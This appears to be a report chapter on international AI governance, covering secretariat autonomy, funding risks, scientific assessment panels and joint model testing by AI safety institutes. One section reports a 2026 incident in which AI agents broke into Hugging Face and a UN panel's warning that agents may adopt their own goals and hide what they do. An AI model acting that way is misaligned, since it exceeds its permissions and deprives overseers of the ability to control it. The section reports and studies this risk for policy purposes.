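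When the first reports arrive, only the staff see all of them. They may notice that the same fault has caused accidents in five countries, and decide how prominently to mention it. They also train officials from national ministries, who may copy the form's definitions into their own rules. If two governments disagree about whether to report near misses, each can tell the staff in confidence what it would accept, and the staff can propose a compromise that neither wanted to suggest first. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), did this in the 1987 ozone talks by meeting the main negotiators informally and offering compromises under his own name.

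Finally, the staff can report a member that breaks the rules. In 1993 the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two suspicious sites in North Korea. The government refused, and the agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council. The referral made the breach public, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

| Activity | What the staff need | How members can block it |
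|---|---|---|
| Setting agendas | The right to propose items | Give the job to a committee of delegates |
| Drafting texts | Lawyers and technical specialists | Start from a government's draft; insist on consensus for every line |
| Controlling information | Regular data, secure computers and analysts | Withhold the data or classify it |
| Training officials | Experienced teachers and travel money | Send nobody, or people who will not use the training |
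| Brokering deals | The trust of both sides | Negotiate directly, without the staff |
| Reporting breaches | Access to evidence and the right to publish | Refuse entry; demand approval of the report |

Members can also remove the head of a secretariat. José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention while the United States was making its case against Saddam Hussein. The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement, and in April 2002 members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but his successor was already in office.

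An AI secretariat would probably find information the hardest of the six to obtain. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warn in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies may be less willing to let a national institute test their models if it will share the results with other countries. Governments may also withhold results about cyberattacks. Without these results, a secretariat could still set agendas and write drafts, but it could hardly tell members that one of them had broken a testing rule.

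### Two theories of staff influence

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argue that international bureaucracies have authority of their own. People defer to officials who apply general rules and have expert knowledge, even when the officials have little money and cannot punish anyone. The staff can use this authority to define the problems that governments then try to solve. Barnett and Finnemore's examples include what "development" means and who counts as a "refugee". In AI, the officials who decide what counts as an "incident" might have similar influence over what governments report and regulate.

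The same respect for rules can make an organisation worse at its job. Barnett and Finnemore describe staff who become so attached to their procedures that they neglect what the procedures are for. Barnett and Finnemore therefore expect secretariats to be powerful, but not necessarily useful.

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins and others, applies principal-agent theory to international bodies. In this theory, member states are "principals" that lend some of their authority to an "agent", the organisation, and can take it back. They limit the staff through detailed mandates, reporting duties, appointments and budgets. The staff still have some freedom, because members cannot watch everything they do and often disagree about whether to stop them.

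The five states from the testing example show how this disagreement helps the staff. Their ideal levels of strictness are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9. Suppose the treaty requires only "adequate" tests. The staff decide what level counts as adequate, and members can replace that level with any other if enough of them agree.

| Votes needed to overrule the staff | Levels the staff can choose safely |
|---|---|
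| 3 of 5 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | Anything from 2 to 8 |
| 5 of 5 | Anything from 1 to 9 |

With a four-vote rule, a level of 7 survives because only three states (those that want 1, 2 and 5) would vote to lower it, and only two (those that want 8 and 9) would vote to raise it. If all five states wanted 5, the staff would have no freedom under any of these rules. The table exaggerates the staff's freedom on subjects that a powerful state cares about, because a single member that objects can withhold its money or ignore the decision.

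Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent theory has to assume in advance what the staff want in order to tell when they are pursuing their own aims. The objection is reasonable, but the two theories overlap more than this dispute suggests, since staff can act independently in both. Their predictions would differ most if members united against their secretariat. Under principal-agent theory, the staff's influence would disappear, while Barnett and Finnemore would expect governments to keep using at least some of the staff's ideas and definitions.

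### Autonomy on paper and in practice

Both theories can encourage governments to worry about staff escaping their control. Lall (2017) argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* that governments are usually the greater danger. They set up an organisation for a common purpose, but when circumstances change, they are tempted to use it for narrower national aims.

Lall tested this on 53 organisations, most of them working on development, health, education, humanitarian aid or the environment. Five governments had rated how well these organisations met their objectives, controlled costs and responded to the people they served. In a survey, Lall asked the head of each organisation whether, in practice, the staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the agenda, and whether the governing body voted by majority. Lall combined the answers with the share of money from sources other than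 governments to make an index of autonomy with a maximum of six points. A second index covered the same matters as set out in the organisation's formal rules.

After controlling for an organisation's age, number of staff and whether it had offices abroad, each additional point of autonomy in practice was associated with a performance rating 0.111 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. For each point of formal autonomy, the rating was 0.018 higher, too small a difference to distinguish from no effect. The two autonomy indexes were only weakly correlated (0.35), so a founding treaty is a poor guide to how much freedom the staff will have.

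Two UN food agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme, each had about 4,000 full-time staff and almost worldwide membership, but their staff differed in influence. Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general proposes policies and drafts the budget, but in practice committees of national delegates did most of this. Members nearly always decided by consensus, even where the rules provided for a vote. At the World Food Programme, the staff wrote the plans and the budget. During the Cold War they pushed through aid projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite informal American opposition. Governments rated the World Food Programme among the best organisations and the FAO among the worst.

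The statistical model explained only about 22% of the differences in average ratings. The ratings mostly concern aid and services, which governments are glad to see delivered well, so they provide little evidence about whether an independent secretariat can get a powerful state to accept a limit on its own companies.

Lall found more autonomy where the work was technical and the organisation had strong partners outside government. AI safety is technical, but suitable partners are harder to find, because partners protect an organisation best when they share its aims and have much more money than it does. In AI, the richest potential partners are the companies that a secretariat might have to criticise. A University of Oxford summary of Lall's later book also stresses alliances with nonstate actors, but an AI body would need to choose its allies more carefully than a food agency does.

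### Small secretariats and lifeless ones

A small secretariat can have influence. *Managers of global change* (2009), edited by Biermann and Siebenhüner, contains nine detailed case studies of bodies that deal with the environment, ranging from the World Bank to the staff of single treaties. The studies examine whether staff changed what governments knew, what they agreed and what they could carry out. *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* (Biermann, Siebenhüner and colleagues, 2009) sets out three groups of possible causes of this influence: the nature of the problem, the rules set by governments, and the organisation's own people and procedures.

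The tiny ozone secretariat was influential. The staff of the UN desertification convention helped keep "desertification" in use as a political concept, which fits Barnett and Finnemore's account. The climate secretariat was larger but worked in what one of the researchers called a straitjacket, because governments disagreed strongly about climate policy and wanted to keep control of it. UNEP had few staff, relied on voluntary funding and had no formal right to start negotiations on new legal rules, yet Tolba became a central figure in the ozone talks.

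Biermann reports in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* that the climate secretariat has since gained more freedom. After the Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed, governments let its staff work more with cities, companies and campaigners. The secretariat now has about 500 employees and an annual budget of $90 million. Nine case studies cannot show how often this happens, but the climate secretariat's history shows that a secretariat's influence can change while its subject stays the same.

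Other organisations keep operating but no longer serve their purpose. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. It counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and shared history would predict. An organisation that still met but whose members traded less than predicted was a "zombie". About 52% were alive, nearly 38% zombies and about 10% dead. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of all intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died.

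Gray found that organisations were more active when their staff had real autonomy and they were based in places where capable people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives diplomats posted there, which was zero for Brussels, 25% for Jakarta and 50% for Freetown. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous, but had trouble filling senior posts after crime and poverty made the capital less attractive.

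Hardship pay is a rough measure, because the crime or instability that drives away good staff may also reduce trade. Gray's definition can also miss useful work in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade in its first fifteen years but became important in peacekeeping. An AI body that failed to agree on a testing rule might likewise be useful for passing on incident warnings.

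### Whether autonomy causes success

Governments may give staff more freedom because the organisation already works well, or because they agree so much that control seems unnecessary. Either would make autonomy look more effective than it is, a problem similar to the selection effect in treaties.

Lall tried to address the first possibility by predicting each organisation's autonomy from the technical difficulty of its work, and found that this predicted autonomy was still related to performance. The method assumes that technical work improves performance only by giving staff more autonomy. This is doubtful, because one of the two measures of technical difficulty was the share of senior managers with relevant advanced qualifications, and such managers may be better at their jobs however much autonomy they have. Lall acknowledges that the assumption can't be verified and treats the result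 with caution.

Lall and Gray both took account of how similarly members voted at the UN, to allow for prior agreement, and their main results held. But countries that vote alike on the Middle East may still disagree about food aid or AI. The climate secretariat is more persuasive evidence that staff can gain freedom even where governments disagree, since it gained freedom after a major disagreement, though it still needed the governments' permission.

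Autonomy therefore probably helps somewhat in organisations whose members share a basic purpose, but none of these studies shows an independent staff turning a deadlock into an agreement.

### What different bodies can afford

The three weapons bodies differ greatly in size. The figures below are rounded and describe the mid-2020s.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
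| IAEA | A little over €400 million, regular budget | About 2,500 | Inspects nuclear sites; its board can report a state to the Security Council |
| OPCW | About €80 million | About 500 | Inspects declared sites; can inspect a suspected site if a member asks |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | About $2 million, including members' meetings | 4 | Organises meetings and collects declarations; cannot inspect |
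| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No separate total found | No separate total found | Assessment and discussion only |
| OECD | Over €300 million for all subjects; AI share not found | Over 3,000 for all subjects; AI share not found | Recommendations, reviews and voluntary reporting |

The IAEA also works on cancer treatment and reactor safety, and safeguards take roughly two-fifths of its regular budget. That is still far more than the biological weapons unit has. The unit had only three staff until members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. It has less money largely because it has no right to inspect, and so does not need hundreds of inspectors.

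Legal powers may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This power is unusually strong, but no member has ever used it.

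For AI, the most important figures are missing. The UN does not appear to publish how many people work on its Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, or what the two bodies cost. When the General Assembly created them in 2025, it told the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources, which meant relying on staff who already had other work. Shortly afterwards, the Assembly cut thousands of posts from the UN's 2026 budget. The OECD's totals also cover tax, education and much else, so they cannot show how many people are available to check companies' reports on AI.

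Pay is another constraint, because the UN employs technical specialists on the same salary scales as its other professionals, while AI companies offer some of the same people much more. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years' service, which prevents officials from becoming entrenched but also forces experienced people to leave. An AI secretariat might do better with short secondments from universities and national institutes, provided no single country supplies most of the secondees.

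Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat for the Network, funded jointly by its members. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent positions, and one to three more positions would rotate among other countries. This would give the secretariat good technical knowledge at little cost. But representatives of national institutes would still answer to their own governments, and they would find it awkward to write a report criticising an American or British company.

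### When one country pays 22%

The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and roughly a quarter of the IAEA's. Suppose a new AI organisation has a budget of €100 million, and one member owes 22% of it. It spends €75 million on salaries, which it cannot cut that year, and €25 million on everything else, including travel, computers and training.

If the member withholds its whole share, the organisation receives €78 million. After paying salaries, it has €3 million left for work that was meant to cost €25 million. A 22% loss of income therefore cuts spending on everything except salaries by 88%. The staff keep their jobs but cannot travel to inspections or pay for computing time to run tests.

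| Unpaid share of the budget | Left after salaries | Cut in other spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €25 million | 0% |
| 10% | €15 million | 40% |
| 11% | €14 million | 44% |
| 22% | €3 million | 88% |
| 25% | Nothing | 100% |

A member can do serious damage without leaving the organisation by paying only half its share, as in the 11% row. If it withholds everything for several years, the organisation will eventually have to cut its staff by about 22% to restore the original balance between salaries and other spending. The organisation may lose its best people sooner, because they can find other jobs most easily.

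The UN has had trouble collecting dues for years. By early 2026 the United States owed more than $2 billion to the regular budget, and Guterres warned that the organisation faced financial collapse. UN rules made the shortfall worse by requiring the organisation to credit members for unspent money, including money it had never received. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly only once it owes as much as two full years' dues, so a government can pay late for a long time without this penalty.

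China's share of the UN budget is now about 20%. An AI organisation that used the UN's scale would therefore depend on the two leading AI powers for about 42% of its money. Either government could stop most of the organisation's practical work by withholding its dues, and so could punish the organisation for unwelcome findings without winning a vote.

Scientific bodies can depend even more heavily on a few countries for money. Biermann notes that 17 countries provided 95% of the income of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the United States alone provided 39% until 2017. Four countries, including the United States, provided 77% of the funding for the secretariat of a similar panel on biodiversity. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from both panels.

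An organisation can survive the departure of a large member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's death, but the exit of a region's leading power can also lead to reform. An AI body could prepare by capping each member's share at 10%, so that losing one payer would cut other spending by 40% instead of 88%. It could also hold six months' spending in reserve and ask for dues several years ahead. A lower cap would make other governments pay more, and some might object that the countries earning most from AI should bear the cost.

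A fee on AI companies would make the secretariat less dependent on governments, but the companies could threaten to stop paying. Governments could reduce this risk by collecting the fee by law and passing the money on without letting companies attach conditions, though a government could still withhold it.

### Signs of trouble

A secretariat is captured when one member or a small group controls work that should serve everyone. It is starved when it lacks the means to do work that members say they want. Members may also give it a task for appearance's sake, without wanting it done. The same sign can have more than one cause, so the last column lists suggested checks.

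| Sign | Likely trouble | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates write the proposals that the rules assign to staff | Capture | Whether one group of members benefits |
| One country supplies most of the experts or their pay | Capture | Whether reports treat that country's companies more gently |
| Members remove the head before the term ends | Capture | Whether they had evidence of misconduct |
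| Dues arrive late and posts stay empty | Starvation | Whether the same governments pay other bodies on time |
| Ministers stop coming and send junior officials | Starvation, or an unwanted task | Whether the work has simply become routine |
| The body receives new duties but no new money | An unwanted task | Whether members reject a costed plan |
| Staff must report on companies but cannot see their records | An unwanted task | Whether governments could grant access and refuse |
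| The name keeps changing and the results do not | An unwanted task | Whether members ever use the body's work |

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record before deciding how to reform it. A quiet period need not mean failure, since regular meetings can preserve legal authority and experience until the politics change. Gray also distinguishes a lack of political demand from a lack of staff capacity, because extra money helps only with the second.

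The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention lacks both resources and powers. In 2018 unpaid dues threatened members' annual meetings, and governments created a reserve fund. Many members fail to submit their yearly declarations, and some lack officials to prepare them. A larger staff could help these members, but it would still have no right to enter a laboratory.

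## Building a common scientific assessment

Experts can tell governments what the published evidence shows even if they have no right to enter a laboratory. When the UN Scientific Panel released its first report in July 2026, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News (2026). Tony Oweke, who helped create the Panel, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that work on climate and biodiversity shows such bodies can spur collective action if governments accept them as legitimate and scientists find them credible.

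A common scientific assessment can lead to shared norms only if governments accept the same facts and then want similar policies because of them. Governments in climate diplomacy have agreed much more on the facts than on the policies.

### When expert agreement matters

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts change policy. He called these experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. A whole profession rarely qualifies. Economists, for instance, disagree too much, but Keynesian economists might count.

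Haas's main example was the Mediterranean, where governments agreed in 1975 on a plan against pollution, although several of them were enemies. The UN Environment Programme gave marine scientists equipment and training, and some later advised or worked in ministries. Algeria's leaders had suspected that environmental rules were a way to hold back poor countries. Haas found that Algeria and Egypt adopted stronger controls once these scientists had gained influence at home.

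He expected experts to matter most when leaders are unsure how a problem will affect their country, which often happens after a shock. The experts also have to agree with one another and have access to the people who decide. Leaders who already know what they want can pick experts who support them.

Rivals have sometimes learned from experts too. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that missile defences were harmless because they saved lives. American scientists and strategists had been arguing to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings that such defences would push both sides to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives the experts much of the credit, but the Soviet Union also had reason to fear that American defences would be better than its own.

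AI only partly meets Haas's conditions. Leaders are uncertain, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a shock. Experts have access to government in countries with AI safety institutes, though the White House has dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. AI falls shortest on agreement among experts, because AI researchers still dispute how far present evidence supports predictions about much more capable systems.

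### How the climate panel works

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. They nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses authors from among them. The authors assess published research and do no new experiments. Other experts review the first draft, and then experts and governments review the second.

In an unusual last step, delegates from up to 195 governments meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, and the authors cannot force governments to keep it, though they can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income and might have suggested who should cut more. Few ministers read the full report, where the figures remained.

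*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes that governments' involvement in IPCC assessments makes it easier for them to use the findings in policy. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

Some of the IPCC's effects are easy to trace. In October 2018 it published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the British government asked its official climate advisers what the findings meant for the country's targets. They recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, almost every government accepted a text that repeated the report's figure of a 45% cut in carbon dioxide by 2030 from 2010 levels.

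Governments had approved the report's summary line by line, but two months after the report appeared, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it at a UN climate conference. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment.

Researchers have found that an assessment's influence varies with its audience. *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell and three colleagues, concluded that people use an assessment if they find it relevant, credible and fair. In a 2001 study of India, Frank Biermann found that international assessments had made little impression on experts there, partly because few Indians had taken part. Haas thought that scientists are more persuasive when they work out their findings away from governments, and he criticised governments'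 close control over the IPCC. His advice conflicts with the case for line-by-line approval, since officials may trust a text more if they helped to write it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Bengio and his colleagues drew inspiration from the IPCC, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*, but did not copy its procedure. Bengio leads a team of independent writers and has the final say on the text. The secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute.

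Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who can comment on drafts and record dissent. Australia's representative is Professor Bronwyn Fox, according to *International AI safety report 2025* from the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Reviewers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment. Pouget and colleagues report that the Irish representative recorded a concern that the tone of the May 2024 interim version was "excessively negative". They add that the countries involved were mostly rich and that the writers could not use secret company data.

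Ninety-six experts produced the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, with an advisory panel that included representatives of 30 countries, among them the United States and China. Time magazine reported that Britain, China and the EU backed the second edition, of February 2026, but the United States declined to. A government that backs the report supports the process without committing to any finding, so Washington lost little by declining. The refusal still weakens any claim that the two leading AI powers share the report's account of the facts.

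### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, and Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the whole list. The list was approved by 117 votes to 2. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not record a vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

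Members of this majority wanted different things from the Panel. China's delegate asked it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, according to the United Nations. Britain's delegate urged the Panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of a Russian appointee's links to a state-owned bank.

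The Panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies, and it can add briefs on subjects it chooses. Its mandate excludes military AI, where some of the sharpest rivalry lies. Members must declare their financial and other interests. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. No UN official or government approves the text.

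The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its first report in three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. It also covers AI's benefits in fields such as medicine and science. The report represents the members' "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell how many members disagreed with a finding, or why.

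The report also gives a rare account of who staffs and funds the Panel. It lists 21 people in the secretariat, nine of them rapporteurs from various UN bodies. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. The secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which the Panel could not have done its work. Like the older scientific bodies, the Panel therefore depends on a few donors.

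| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | An elected bureau, from nominees | Britain chose the chair; the chair leads the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who can object | Any member government, to any line of the summary | Governments' nominees can comment and dissent | Panel members only |
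| Who has the final say | Governments on the summary, within limits set by the authors | The chair | The Panel |
| Secretariat | Its own office in Geneva | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with staff from other UN bodies |
| Scope | Climate science, effects and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI |
| Usual pace | Five to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs in between |

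In 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended two AI assessments. Governments would help write a slow, broad UN report, as they do at the IPCC, while independent scientists would produce a fast annual report on advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN process run by scientists alone might cover the risks inadequately and still fail to win governments' support. The UN nevertheless chose independent experts for its assessment, so governments have not approved the text of either AI assessment line by line.

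Speed is a good argument for that choice. According to the Panel's report, one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in a six-year cycle. But the choice also makes it easier for a government that dislikes the assessment to dismiss it as somebody else's opinion.

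### The September brief and its critics

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to loss of control: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

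*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It describes methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. It comes closest to a political judgement when it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a term that normally refers to states' joint defence against threats to peace.

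At the launch, several members criticised the way people talk about AI risk. Asked about former AI company employees who had predicted human extinction, Joëlle Barral, also a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people treat AI either as certain doom or as unimportant. Bengio, who has often warned of catastrophe himself, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

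These members did not deny the danger, and their caution probably makes the brief more credible to officials who distrust alarming predictions. But the Panel said in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a dramatic conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, although the brief also relies on wider research and the Panel described the incident as only the latest sign of misaligned goals.

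### An agreement among scientists in Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agreement among researchers and has no official status among states. Singapore's government hosted the meeting in May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the text, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Some contributors worked for governments or AI safety institutes, but none had the authority to make commitments on behalf of a country.

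The contributors agreed on research priorities, which is easier than agreeing on prohibitions. The priorities cover assessing risks, building safer systems, keeping control of them, and preparing society for failures. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The contributors also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. This limits what a scientific assessment can achieve. If a company knows how to secure a test but skips the work to save time, another report on securing tests will not help much.

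The three AI documents are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Leslie Teo of Singapore belongs to the Panel and contributed to the Consensus. Such overlap is normal in an epistemic community and helps ideas spread, but a government should not treat agreement among the three as independent confirmation of a finding.

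### Looking for influence

An assessment's influence is clearest when officials cite it while changing a rule they would otherwise have kept. The International AI Safety Report may have influenced California in this way. Experts advising the governor drew on it in a June 2025 report on frontier AI, and the state based its September 2025 frontier AI law partly on their advice. But the governor had asked for that advice after vetoing an earlier safety bill, so California was already looking for an acceptable law.

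People can also bring ideas into rules. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter covers many of the risks in his report. This is close to the route Haas described, although the EU passed the law behind the Code before the report's first full edition came out.

The AI summits have been less encouraging. The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, so governments had recent evidence, but their summit statements still left out the thresholds promised at Seoul.

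The UN Panel's reports are too recent for a firm judgement. Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier models on the same day as the September brief, and dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed both. The leaders must have agreed on their text beforehand, so the published brief cannot have prompted it. Two days later in the Security Council, the American and Chinese speakers repeated their governments' existing positions.

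China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the brief's main findings, including the phrase about collective security, in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). This shows that Beijing was comfortable with the findings, but they concerned an American company's failure and did China no harm. Beijing's reaction to a similar brief about a Chinese laboratory would be much more informative.

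Although Oweke was interested in the Panel, he told Stokel-Walker that September's events were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He called persuading Washington to value the organisation "an extremely uphill task".

### Whether facts can move rivals

Realists would expect these disappointing results. If two governments disagree because each wants to lead in AI, giving both the same facts will not remove the conflict and may sharpen it. The UN Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An official in Beijing could read this as a reason to build faster.

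Facts about a shared danger, by contrast, can change what a government thinks it would gain by racing. In the experimental game described earlier, each player's expected payoff was 59 if both chose safety, and 68 multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster if both raced. Suppose government A puts the chance of disaster at 5% and government B puts it at 20%.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Value if both race | Value if both choose safety | Better result |
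|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (A at first) | 64.6 | 59 | Both race |
| 20% (B at first) | 54.4 | 59 | Both choose safety |
| 15% (both, after one assessment) | 57.8 | 59 | Both choose safety |
| 10% (both, after another assessment) | 61.2 | 59 | Both race |

An assessment that persuades both governments the probability is 15% gives them a common interest in safety, but if it persuades both that the probability is 10%, neither wants restraint even though they agree on the facts. Whether agreement helps therefore depends on what the facts are. The September brief gave no probability, so it could not settle whether agreement would help, though a made-up figure would have been worse. Even at 15%, each government might hope to race while the other held back, so they would also need a way to check on each other.

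The ozone case is the best historical support for the reply to the realists. On 4 March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told American senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had substitutes in development and could profit from a ban, so the evidence was not the only reason for its decision. But new evidence had emerged in those three weeks, while DuPont's commercial position had hardly changed.

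AI scientists are most likely to have this kind of effect on loss of control and incident warnings, where rivals could suffer the same harm. They have little to offer in the dispute over advanced chips, which exists because Washington and Beijing both understand what those chips can do.

An international assessment of incidents could also tell governments something they cannot find out alone. The Panel's brief notes that no single company or country sees enough failures to recognise every pattern. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that detecting incidents and sharing information about them was a realistic task for international action. The Panel currently depends on what others disclose. It was able to write about the Hugging Face break-in because both companies had published accounts and the research organisation METR had investigated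 the agents' behaviour. If a laboratory in any country keeps a similar failure secret, the Panel has no power to ask for the records.

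## Turning statements into common testing practice

Unlike the UN Scientific Panel, an AI safety institute can test a model itself if it has access. If several institutes tested models in the same way, governments would have a common practice even while they disagreed about AI policy. The Network is the main attempt to create such a practice.

### Ten members and a coordinator

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding statement called for "complementarity and interoperability", which roughly means institutes should divide the work and be able to use each other's results. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that the statement set no specific goals or procedures. It only listed activities that cooperation "may include".

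The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump's election victory, with the United States as chair. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) described them as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm. The meeting also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

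At the time, Adan and colleagues thought the Network was more a gathering of organisations than an organisation. They proposed a small secretariat and three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote, newcomers would join working groups, and companies or university centres could observe.

There is no public sign that members adopted any of this. Instead, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they made Britain the Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They also renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The British announcement focused mainly on public trust and AI adoption. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI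 measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the same ten members as in San Francisco.

### Three scores for one model

The Network has published three joint tests.

| Date | Models | Subject | Languages | Who ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14 in the knowledge test | US, UK, Singapore |
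| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Harmful requests; cybersecurity | 10 for harmful requests | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models in the fraud and leakage tests | Agents: fraud, leaks of private data, cybersecurity | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

For the first exercise, the institutes chose well-known public tests to compare their methods rather than learn something new about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on one test, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

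All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. But they had set different limits on the length of its answers and used different software to find the final number in the text. If the correct answer is 42 dollars, the test can record a mistake because the limit cuts the model off before it gives the answer, or because the software looks for "42" and finds "forty-two". After the three teams compared their code and read the model's answers together, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%. On the full set of 1,319 problems, that rise is equivalent to about 83 answers.

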